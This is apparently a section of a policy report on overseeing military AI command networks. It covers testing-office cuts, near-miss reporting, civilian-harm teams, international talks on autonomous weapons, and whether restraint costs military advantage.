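All these measures depend on people who can give commanders bad news. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that people who were not responsible for buying weapons would oversee realistic tests of them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

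The military services do most of their own testing, so testing would continue with a smaller central office. But joined systems cross the boundaries between services, and an Army test team has little authority over an Air Force data feed. The central office oversaw more than 200 programmes before the cuts. With a staff of 45, each person would have to cover at least four, just as agents that need repeated testing arrive. Independent testing does delay useful equipment, and cutting the office does save money. But correcting a fault costs much more once 100,000 people rely on the software.

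Testing cannot find everything, so forces also need to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Two years later NASA started a confidential reporting system for American aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally does not penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Pilots can trust NASA with the reports partly because it does not punish them.

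A similar system for command networks could collect cases in which someone caught a false track or an agent's bad advice in time. Those cases would help fill a large gap in the evidence, since investigators mostly study disasters. Voluntary reports cannot show how often errors happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. A record of a network's weaknesses would also be valuable to spies, so a military version would need tight security, which would limit how widely its lessons could be shared.

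Civilian-harm teams check whether civilians use a building, keep lists of protected sites up to date and investigate after a strike. These checks are meant to catch outdated intelligence, which reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, although nobody can say whether a larger team would have prevented the strike. They slow target approval and sometimes lead commanders to call off a strike. Congress required the Pentagon to have a civilian protection centre, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved to close it and reduce the wider programme. Stronger protection would give these teams a fixed minimum staff, access to the targeting system and a right to report directly to the commander.

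### What international talks cover

The longest-running talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's expert group, describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Several of its proposals resemble the technical limits described above. It proposes that states restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement.

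This definition could cover part of a command network. A radar, a recognition model and a missile battery in three places might count as one weapon if they can complete an attack together. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said in September 2026 that the revised definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. A network that waits for approval only because of a software setting might count, though states have not settled that point. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition, so the talks do not cover most of what Maven and Agent Network are said to do.

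In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before a strike. An outdated label in a shared database could lead a weapon to hit that bus. The rule would also stop autonomous weapons from attacking lorries, bridges and buildings while an enemy was using them, which is a considerable military sacrifice.

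The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

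The review conference in November ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can stop a decision. Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

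A newer set of UN meetings does cover command software. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June, where participants discussed Maven and tools that recommend courses of action. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They agreed on little except that more talks would be useful, and the United States did not attend. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre, suggests that these exchanges could grow into a single forum for military AI, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

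The February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, also covered more than weapons. Its declaration supported human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the United States and China were not among them.

Hotlines cost very little and can be used for any incident, whether a weapon or a network caused it. A government whose software has sent ships the wrong way can explain the error before its rival responds. But the caller must first find out what happened, and the other side must answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

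| | Weapons that attack without approval | Software that advises commanders | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks | Yes | No | Non-binding text, more talks until 2028 |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Yes | Yes | No agreed measures |
| A Coruña summit | Yes | Yes | Voluntary declaration, without the US or China |
| Hotlines | Any incident | Any incident | Depends on the two governments |

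### Whether restraint invites defeat

The main objection to all these limits is that an enemy may not adopt them. If one side waits for a second model or a human review while the other fires at once, the side that waits may lose ships and people it could have saved. In RAND's wargame, the side that relied more on human decisions lost the initiative, and the Link 16 trials suggest that a force loses more aircraft when it gives up useful connections.

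A treaty could remove this disadvantage if each side could check that the other was obeying it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and an operator could remove a software limit the day after an inspection. Fujimoto and Benz think that confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits, may suit the present better. Such measures can reduce misunderstandings, but they do not assure either side that the other has slowed down.

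Those who favour dividing the network reply that a brittle one is itself a military weakness. Suppose a fully joined force can handle 100 tasks a day, but only 10 on a day when the enemy disables its central hub. A force divided into cells handles 85 on a normal day and 60 without the hub. The divided force handles more tasks overall if the hub is out on more than about 23 per cent of days. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how often the enemy can disable the hub. Full joining may be better against an enemy who can rarely break the links, but Russian forces, for example, jam Ukrainian links every day. The average may also understate the value of cells, since an enemy will try to disable the hub on the day of its main attack.

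This reply works well for cells, fallback modes, source records and mission command, which help a force keep fighting when the enemy attacks its network. It works less well for caps on strikes, longer reviews and bans on certain targets. Those measures can prevent friendly fire and escalation, but much of their benefit goes to civilians, and they may sometimes cause a force to lose a battle. Armed forces already accept that risk when they obey the law of armed conflict. They can reduce it by applying the strictest limits to planned strikes, where there is usually time to check, and the loosest to defence against incoming missiles.
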